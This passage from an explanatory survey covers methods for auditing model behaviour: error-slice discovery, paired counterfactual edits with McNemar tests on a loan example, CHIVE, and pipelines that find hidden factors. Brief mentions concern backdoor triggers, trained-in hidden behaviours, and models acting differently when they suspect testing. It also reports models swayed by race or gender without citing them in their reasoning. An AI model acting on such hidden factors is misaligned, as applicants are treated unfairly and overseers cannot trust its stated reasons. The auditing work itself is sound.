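where z is the embedding, y the correct label, ŷ the model's prediction and γ a weight. With γ = 0, the method groups inputs only by similarity. A larger γ favours groups whose members also share the same kind of error, such as water birds that the model took for land birds. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class and picks the closest phrase from a long list.

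Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which a model did badly on at least one known group of inputs because of a rare subclass, wrong labels or a misleading correlation. Their method, Domino, found the known groups in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But for misleading correlations in photographs, its clustering did worse than sorting the images by correct label and prediction. Misleading correlations are often what a search for input patterns is meant to find. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also planted weaknesses in classifiers, and found that success in finding them depends on how many there are and which features define them.

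Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they can mention features that the classifier does not use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes the inputs that the model got wrong and finds the concepts whose values most affect the model's decisions. It clusters the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most influence which inputs fall in it.

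The table compares the two methods on models that learned the concepts and classes together. The "top ten" columns give the share of a cluster's ten most typical inputs that belong to the matching known error group, and the other columns give the share for the whole cluster.

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
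| Celebrity faces | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| Pairs of digits | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The concepts can correct an obvious but incomplete explanation. In one cluster, the model mistook land birds in front of lakes for water birds. CB-SLICE traced the errors to the model wrongly predicting "medium size", a property that belongs to water birds in about 94% of cases in the data. The background does not fully explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

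The method requires a concept bottleneck model and a complete set of concept labels. A lender that uses an ordinary language model would first have to build a concept bottleneck model, and errors caused by a concept missing from the labels would still be hard to explain.

### When a cluster suggests the wrong description

Finding a cluster is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a model that recognises objects in photographs. They prepared 60 slices, or groups, of photographs showing aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Twenty came from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of up to 20 photographs and, for each slice, described a group on which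 they thought the model did badly. Three students saw each slice, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right. For 136 of the hypotheses, they found at least 15 photographs each. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

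| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were still wrong. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct (60%) than all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms (61%). All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices.

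A slice can mislead because the algorithm selects for errors. Suppose the loan model makes the wrong decision on 10% of all applications. The log contains 200 letters that mention a guarantor, and the model got 20 of them wrong, the same error rate as for other applications. An algorithm that groups similar errors might return exactly those 20. Because every letter in the cluster mentions a guarantor and every decision is wrong, a reader could wrongly conclude that mentioning a guarantor makes errors more likely.

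An auditor therefore has to check a description against all the inputs that fit it. A keyword search is often too narrow for this. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a search for comments about Muslims, in which the keywords "muslim" and "islam" miss comments that refer to Muslims indirectly. The paper's tool instead has a language model decide whether each text in the dataset fits the description. The auditor can then see the audited model's correct decisions on the matching texts as well as its errors, though the language model will mislabel some texts.

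*ProbeLLM* (2026) tries to improve the description before anyone checks it. For failures at the edge of a cluster, it finds the most similar inputs that the tested model handled correctly. It gives these pairs, along with typical failures from the cluster's centre, to a language model, which writes the description. In the loan example, the pairs would include letters with guarantors that the tested model had judged correctly, which should make the language model less likely to write "mentions a guarantor".

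Clustering may not be the best way to describe errors in text. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested whether several methods could recover known failure patterns in school mathematics problems and exam questions that were already labelled by skill or subject. A label counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. A judge model rated the closest description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

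A simple prompt that gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common scored between 2.86 and 4.47, depending on the model and dataset. One clustering method never scored above 3.25, and another ranged from 1.67 to 4.53. A method that also used correctly answered questions did worse than the simple prompt in six of seven settings. The score measures only whether a method recovers the known patterns. Reporting false patterns doesn't lower it, so it can't show whether including correctly answered questions reduces the kind of mistake that Johnson and colleagues found.

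### Comparing two language models word by word

It is often unclear what counts as an error when a model writes free text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models on existing text. It searches for contexts in which one model gives the actual next word a higher probability than the other does. This requires grey-box access to both models' probabilities.

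The researchers took about 80 million words from websites, books, code and scientific papers. They represented each word as a list of numbers that combined an embedding of its context with the two models' probabilities for the word. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each list from about 50 of 3,000 features. They gave the probabilities extra weight so that the features would reflect differences between the models as well as meaning.

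BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words on which each feature is strongest. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than 2.7. A language model then labels each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard poor labels. The results are contexts such as "exclamation marks after emotional statements" or "'were' after 'if you'".

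The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was clearly worse than the base version at predicting the text overall, but it did better in 17 of the 26 contexts that BehaviorBox found, including the two just mentioned. An average over all the text would not have shown these exceptions. Many of the other differences, such as which model better predicts tabs between paragraphs, are real but unlikely to matter to most users.

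Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the contexts predict what models write. They chose eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", that one of two 13-billion-parameter models had predicted better than the other, and counted how often each model used them in 500 texts it generated. Six of the eight differences were in the expected direction and significant at the 5% level. Only three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, but all six would under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evidence is good for tabs, commas and "https", and weaker for the rest.

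### Limits set by the data and the representation

A pattern that occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs will appear about five times in a log of 50,000. Suppose the loan model usually rejects 25% of applications, but rejects all five of these. The probability of five rejections by chance is 0.25^5, or about 0.001. In a search of 1,199 patterns, this is far above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00004, though it would be convincing if the auditor had suspected this pattern from the start. Splitting the log for replication would leave only two or three examples in each half, and a tool with a minimum frequency of 0.5% would exclude any pattern with fewer than 250 examples. The lender would need 500,000 records to expect 50 examples.

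Analysis cannot find a pattern that is absent from the data, as Stringham and colleagues note. A log of ordinary applications may contain no letter written to manipulate the model, and almost certainly will not contain the secret phrase that activates a hidden trigger. The log also covers only past applicants. If the lender starts advertising to students, their letters may have features that no earlier letter had.

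Whether a search finds a pattern, even a common one, depends on how the inputs are represented. In tests on photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering step the same and changed only the embeddings. Precision was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's own activations than with embeddings from other networks. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it.

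*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in text, even with a person confirming which comments belonged to a group. A simple classifier needed only a few hundred confirmed examples to recognise comments about women or Christians, which tend to share certain words. With fewer than 1,000 examples, it hardly improved at recognising comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with. Those comments have no common vocabulary, so they are scattered among the others.

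An empty result is therefore hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to data about which answers people prefer, none of its 95 candidates passed for the category of precise instruction-following. They could not tell whether the data contained no such pattern or only patterns their code could not express. Repeating the search with a different representation is an easy next step, because inputs that are scattered in one embedding may lie close together in another.

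## Checking by controlled edits that a pattern changes the output

Counterfactual edits can show whether a pattern found in a log changes the output or is only correlated with it. UNMASK ended with this kind of check, but the check works for patterns from any source, including a tester's hunch.

### The procedure

Suppose the lender's log suggests that the model rejects more applicants who mention a church. The test has four steps:

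1. **Write the pairs.** Take 1,000 real letters. Add "I sing in the church choir" to one copy of each and "I sing in the town choir" to the other. Both copies gain a sentence of the same length and tone, so religion is the main difference.
2. **Run both versions.** Submit each copy in a separate call, so that the model cannot see that it is part of a comparison. If the model's answers vary, run every copy several times.
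3. **Compare within pairs.** Count the letters that the model approves only with the town choir and those it approves only with the church choir.
4. **Repeat with other wordings.** For example, compare "I go to church on Sundays" with "I go to football on Sundays".

Editing real inputs keeps the rest of the text realistic. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) built 8,373 pairs from real US mortgage applications. The two versions in each pair had the same finances but different neighbourhoods, one majority-White and the other with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population.

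The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) notes that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of runs, with and without the edit, shows the edit's effect on that input. Otherwise, the decision can change between runs without any edit. If the model approves a letter with probability p, two runs on identical copies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

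Running each copy five times and taking the majority decision reduces this noise but doesn't increase the number of pairs. If a tester runs a thousand letters five times each and counts five thousand pairs instead of a thousand, the p-values will be far too small.

### McNemar's test on the loan model

Suppose the 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Approved with church choir | Rejected with church choir |
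|---|---|---|
| **Approved with town choir** | 610 | 42 |
| **Rejected with town choir** | 18 | 330 |

The model approves 652 of 1,000 letters with the town choir and 628 with the church choir. Mentioning the church therefore lowers the approval rate by 2.4 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 60 pairs in which the decision changed. If the church made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

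z = (42 − 18) / √(42 + 18) = 24 / 7.75 = 3.10,

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. A split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 such experiments by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.9 to 3.9 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Random flips make an effect harder to detect. If 142 decisions had changed one way and 118 the other, the effect would still be 2.4 points, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

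The test has several versions, and the choice between them can determine whether a borderline result counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the "exact" version gave false positives only 2% of the time on average, so it misses real effects more often than necessary. They recommend the version above or the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the loan data, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.0027 and the other two give 0.0019. A tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

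The choice matters here because testing many patterns requires a correction. If the church is one of 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result passes, though not with the exact version. With 40 candidates, the threshold is 0.00125, and the result fails.

A longer list of candidate patterns therefore needs more data. If the true effect is 2.4 points and 6% of decisions change, each pattern needs about 1,550 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when there are 20 candidates, and about 1,720 when there are 40. The increase per pattern is modest, but the total rises from about 31,000 pairs to about 69,000. Dropping weak candidates first, using data that the final test will not reuse, often takes less data overall.

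### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

The town choir serves as a control in the loan example. Other edits, such as swapping "he" and "she" throughout a text, have no neutral version, so the tester has to measure separately how the model reacts to a harmless change.

*Compared to What?* shows why the effect of a controlled edit needs a baseline. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, in 14.9% of cases, and rewording one sentence changed it in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first is not strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

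The harmless edit should change about as much text as the targeted one. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the decisions about whether patients could manage at home, while rewording 60% changed 14%. *Compared to What?* used paraphrases matched in this way to repeat a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, and all 5 involved an expressive writing style and the smaller of two models.

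Measuring how much the answers vary between runs does not replace comparing the edit with a paraphrase. In the same experiment, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original prompt did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a paraphrase did. These 12 results don't prove that gender has no effect, because the experiment had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning would make the comparison too strict.

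Counting flips also misses their direction and any shift too small to change a decision. *Compared to What?* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on deciding whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender, in either direction, flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman cut the model's odds for "professor" by about 40%. A tester who can see the model's probabilities should therefore compare them as well as the decisions.

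Comparing more than two versions at once can also make an edit seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a tester scores an applicant under six names and takes the gap between the highest and lowest score. Even if names have no effect, this gap will on average be 2.25 times the gap between two runs with one name (if the scores are normally distributed), because six scores spread out more than two. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the study made this mistake, presenting a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The tester should instead compare the gap across six names with the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs on the same input.

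### Repeating the edit in other words

A result from one wording may not apply to the property the tester has in mind. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. The researchers signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement.

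In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two of the signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. A tester who used only one signal would have found a different direction of bias from the one most signals showed 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

One reason is that each signal also changes other features of the prompt. For example, dialect lowers its reading level and earlier conversations raise it, and reading level helped predict the responses in all nine combinations. One model, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from dialect when asked, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice, so OLMo 2 was probably responding to the language itself.

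Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each signal, with the range, instead of a single average. If mentioning the church choir lowered approvals but mentioning Sunday attendance did not, the lender would have evidence about the effect of one sentence but little about the effect of religion.

### How edits go wrong

| Fault | Example in a loan application | How it shows | How to check |
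|---|---|---|---|
| Several properties change | A new first name also suggests a different social class | Other wordings of the edit give different results | Compare length, tone and reading level; ask readers or a model what each version implies |
| The input becomes implausible | The form says "permanent job", but the letter still mentions "my clients" | The two versions contradict themselves in different ways, or the effect disappears on realistic pairs | Read the whole input for consistency; use combinations found in real records |
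| The correct answer changes | "Self-employed for three years" becomes "for one year" | Decisions change in the direction the policy requires | Work out the correct decision for both versions |
| The edit fails | The editing model returns the letter unchanged or cut short | The versions are identical or very different in length | Compare the two texts automatically |

A single edit can change several properties of the input at once. Names are a common example, because they carry information about class and familiarity as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked a model what the names in their benchmark suggested, the social class it gave varied with the race each name was meant to suggest. They therefore describe their results as responses to everything a name conveys. A second edit can sometimes separate the properties, for instance by swapping in a name that suggests the same race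 but a different class, though no set of names separates them completely.

**Implausible inputs.** Changing one field of an input can make it contradict another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a medical record in which the patient's age and menopausal status no longer agree. A model may react to the contradiction, in which case its output reveals little about how it treats real patients. The paper avoids this by comparing the original with another real record instead of an edited one. But real records seldom differ in only one respect, so it is harder to identify which difference changed the output.

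When an edit changes the model's output, the change is a fault only if the correct answer stayed the same. Under the lender's third rule, reducing an applicant's time in business from three years to one should lead to rejection. The edit still measures an effect, but the model would be at fault if its decision did not change. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests AI reviewers with edits that should leave the verdict alone, such as switching from American to British spelling, and with edits that damage the paper's reasoning and should change the verdict. People checked whether the edits to the reasoning had the intended effect, looked plausible and changed as little as possible. They sometimes disagreed, for example about whether inserting "significant" had added a statistical claim.

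**Failed edits.** When language models write the edits, some will not contain the intended change. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) discards edited texts that are unchanged, badly shortened or missing something the edit needs, such as a cause and effect to reverse. Failed edits left in the data usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Discarding them can introduce bias if edits fail more often on certain kinds of letter, so the tester should report how many they dropped and from which groups.

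### CHIVE: investigating one behaviour at a time

The loan test starts with a pattern and asks whether it changes the output. It is also possible to start with a surprising output and search for its cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four stages:

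1. **Sampling.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screening.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected they are. It keeps behaviours that score at least 3 out of 5 and occur in at least 30% of answers. For each, it writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour. This question stays fixed from then on.
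3. **Investigation.** The second model proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study answers again 30 times, and a separate model applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. **Verification.** A judge model reads the record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. Investigations enter the evaluation data only if they average at least 8 over five judgements.

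An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the edits and $0.75 for verification. Running the model under study costs extra. A cheaper version, with fewer edits, 10 answers per prompt and one judgement, costs about $0.90.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, giving 2 to 9 for these inputs. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, only 1 of 30 answers had the error.

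Further edits tested other wordings and rival explanations:

| Edit | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None (max and min) | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
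| User asks the model to find bugs | 43% |

The model made the error more often when the names suggested limits more strongly. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, so the rest of the script was not the main cause.

CHIVE also found patterns that the model's reasoning did not mention. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and explained that it was a big hit. When the show was moved from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 answers.

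These experiments explain behaviour on one prompt. To claim that parameter names mislead Gemma in general, a tester would need to rename parameters in many scripts and compare the pairs. The method also detects only large effects. With 30 answers per version, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so CHIVE could not detect an effect as small as the 2.4 points in the loan example.

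Its edits also have the usual faults. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results for Gemma into claims about whether a described edit would change a behaviour, and checked 1,637 of them. When another agent repeated the edits from their descriptions, 204 of the results did not replicate. Another 139 replicated but came from edits that changed more than one thing.

### When a pattern matters only alongside another

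The parameter names also show what an interaction looks like. CHIVE tried changing one name at a time:

| First parameter | Second parameter | Answers with the error |
|---|---|---|
| max | min | 87% |
| a | min | 17% |
| max | offset | 7% |
| a | b | 3% |

The two names together raise the error rate by 84 points over "a" and "b". Separately, "min" raises it by 14 points and "max" by 4, but with 30 answers per version, both increases could be due to chance. If we treat "offset" as equivalent to "b", the interaction is 87 − 17 − 7 + 3 = 66 points.

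The result of an edit therefore depends on the starting input. Changing either name in the original script makes the error almost disappear, but adding "max" or "min" to a script with neutral names has little effect, so a tester who starts there may drop the right candidate. It is a good idea to test both removing the pattern from inputs that have it and adding it to inputs that do not.

An average over many inputs can also hide an interaction. In the loan example, all 24 net rejections could have come from 100 applicants with large debts, making the effect 24 percentage points for them and zero for everyone else. Splitting the pairs by debt would reveal this difference, but applicants with large debts may also differ from the rest in other ways. To test whether debt itself causes the difference, the tester must edit both properties and run four versions of each application. The two debt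 levels should lead to the same decision under the policy, such as 5% and 35% of income for a high earner.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an overall effect of the same size. This is because, if the tester splits the pairs into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

Interactions between features are also easy to find by accident, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from documents. One feature improved the quality score by 0.29 when used alone but by only about 0.06 when a second feature was on. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this difference. But it was the only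 one of 11 interactions to stand out, which is roughly what chance would produce, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when other judge models did the scoring.

### Can activation-reading tools predict which edits matter?

Running edits takes many queries, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test whether tools that read a model's activations can provide this information. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The edit had changed it by at least 50 points in roughly half of the cases, and by at most 15 in the others.

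Opus made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A **sparse autoencoder** splits an activation into features, each with a short label.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Two other models also made the predictions. A score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen edit that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

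| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B and when Opus could make more tool calls.

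The tools often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the connection for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the output. Its descriptions could also mislead. In one case, Gemma answered a request about streamers' goals by looking up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

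Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this finding. Anyone who can query the model can simply run the edit, so the prediction task is a proxy for harder questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The tools may be more useful for those questions. All three tools read activations, and improved versions of them, or methods that analyse a model's weights or circuits, might do better. The study excluded tools that alter activations because using them would come close to running the experiment, and nobody knows how high a score is possible without running it.

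The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations that isn't in the prompt. In their own cases, the cause was in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which part mattered.

Altering activations can help explain how a known pattern has its effect. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. They transferred activations between the two versions and traced much of the suggestion's influence to the question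 itself and to punctuation and line breaks. Their method needs a pair of prompts, so the tester must already have an edit in mind.

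## Generating candidate patterns automatically and testing them

A controlled edit can only test a pattern that someone has proposed. Language models can propose patterns as well as write the edits and compare the outputs, so a single run can test hundreds of candidates. A pipeline of this kind is a hybrid method with four parts:

- **A source of candidates**, usually a language model that reads a sample of inputs, outputs or both.
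- **A generator of test inputs**, which might turn the candidate "informal tone" into pairs of loan letters that differ only in tone.
- **A measure of effect**, such as a difference in approval rates or the amount of disagreement between several models.
- **A stopping rule**, which determines when to accept a candidate, drop it or end the search.

CHIVE has the same parts but investigates one surprising answer at a time. Other pipelines look for patterns that hold across thousands of inputs.

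### From 30 applications to a tested list

The pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues ran on the loan applications looks for patterns that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its written reasoning. It has six steps:

1. **Choose examples.** An algorithm sorts the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts, and the pipeline takes three from each.
2. **Propose candidates.** OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs and lists properties that might sway a decision, with an instruction for adding each property and another for removing it. It sees none of the audited model's answers.
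3. **Write and check the pairs.** A cheaper model follows the instructions to produce two versions of each input. A judge model rates up to 100 pairs per candidate, and the pipeline keeps the candidate if at least 75% of them isolate the property.
4. **Drop what the model cites.** The audited model answers the original inputs. If more than 30% of its answers give a property as a reason, the pipeline drops that property.
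5. **Test in stages.** The first stage uses 20 inputs from each cluster, and later stages use more. After each stage, the pipeline applies McNemar's test to the pairs. It also drops a property if the model cites it in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.
6. **Stop early.** The pipeline accepts a candidate once the evidence is strong enough, and drops it if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

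Testing after every stage increases the risk of a false positive, so the early thresholds are very strict. If a candidate needs a test statistic of z with all the data, it needs z/√t when the pipeline has used a share t of the inputs. Eighty-four loan candidates reached the statistical test for Claude Sonnet 4, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/84, or about 0.0006, which corresponds to z = 3.43. After 200 of the 2,500 applications, a candidate would need z = 12.1, which would take at least 148 changed decisions, all in the same direction. After 1,490 applications, it would need z = 4.4.

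Most candidates never get that far. These are the numbers for Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task:

| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by o3 | 256 |
| After removing duplicates | 191 |
| After checking the edits | 152 |
| After dropping properties cited in the original answers | 84 |
| After dropping properties cited when the decision changed | 25 |
| With a significant effect | 3 |

Early stopping reduced the number of pairs per candidate by about 40%. The whole study cost about $5,000 in model fees, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that it would have cost about $7,500 without early stopping.

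### Six properties behind 52 findings

The researchers also tested hiring, with 1,336 résumés for a software job, and university admissions, with 1,500 applications. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, they audited GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The pipeline flagged 52 significant effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4.

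That total counts every model and every wording of a candidate separately. Gender alone appears under six descriptions in the hiring task. The 52 findings concern only six properties:

| Property | Group favoured | Tasks | Models | Largest effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | women | all three | 7 | 6.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | minorities | all three | 6 | 6.0 |
| English proficiency | fluent writers | loans | 3 | 4.8 |
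| Formality of tone | formal writers | loans | 2 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | Spanish speakers | hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
| Religion | minority religions | loans | 1 | 3.7 |

The pipeline detected the gender and race effects that earlier researchers had found by hand on the same résumés. In one of the ethnicity pairs, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 treated this as a possible sign of fraud when the applicant was "Caucasian" and as a strength when he was "African American".

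English proficiency, formality and Spanish were new. The job did not require Spanish. To test whether the effect came from speaking a second language or from an association with an ethnic group, Arcuschin and colleagues added Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and ran them through four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four, whereas the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, where the pipeline had found the original effect.

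### Patterns the pipeline leaves out

Filtering out properties the model cites suits a search for hidden reasons, but it removes some of the largest effects. Good English raised acceptance in the hiring task by 21.5 points, but the pipeline left it out because the model cited it in 79% of the relevant answers. A tester who wants every pattern that changes the output should keep the cited ones in a separate list. The filter also makes models hard to compare. The pipeline reported nothing for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, but applicants' backgrounds may still have affected its decisions, because Grok often discusses them, even if only to call them irrelevant.

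Some properties go untested because the editing model can't change them in isolation. In the hiring task, 167 of 257 candidate properties failed the check on edits, including age, seniority and résumé length. The "long" résumés were only 4.9% longer than the originals, while the "short" ones were 34.9% shorter and left out real achievements. The check rightly rejected these pairs, so the study has no result for résumé length. The check is also imperfect. On 75 pairs, the judge model's rating on a five-point scale was within one point of a person's 80% of the time.

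For 17 of the 52 findings, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero even though the finding passed a much stricter test. This is because the intervals were calculated as if the two versions of the applications were unrelated samples, while McNemar's test compares them pair by pair. In the earlier example of the church and town choirs, the paired interval ran from 0.9 to 3.9 points, but treating the two sets of 1,000 letters as unrelated would widen it to −1.8 to 6.6. The intervals that include zero are therefore not a good reason to reject the findings, though they are of little use for judging how large the effects are.

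Strict tests hide weak patterns, but they also tend to inflate the reported effects of the patterns that pass. If two patterns are equally strong, the one that happens to look stronger in the sample is more likely to pass. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because strict tests exclude borderline results, but those effect sizes may be too large. Measuring the accepted patterns again on fresh inputs would correct the inflation.

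A property's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it has no effect. If one decision in five changes, a test with 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points, so it will often miss smaller ones. The researchers later rewrote the résumé pairs three times for nine properties and measured the effects on Gemma 3 12B. The average effect was 1.6 points for the four properties that the pipeline had reported in earlier runs and 2.0 points for the five it had not reported.

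### Disagreement between models as the signal

Loan decisions are easy to compare, but many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that different models handle differently. They wanted to find gaps in model specifications, the documents where developers describe how their models should behave.

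The candidates were pairs of values that might conflict. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values, then two more versions in which the user leans towards one of them. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

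After removing refusals and incomplete texts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of which were clearly distinct. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

To measure disagreement, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each model's answer received a score for both values. The disagreement on a request is the larger of the two standard deviations:

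D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

The researchers called disagreement high when D was at least 1.5, for example when six of the twelve models score 2 and the other six score 5. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the twelve diverged on more than 70,000.

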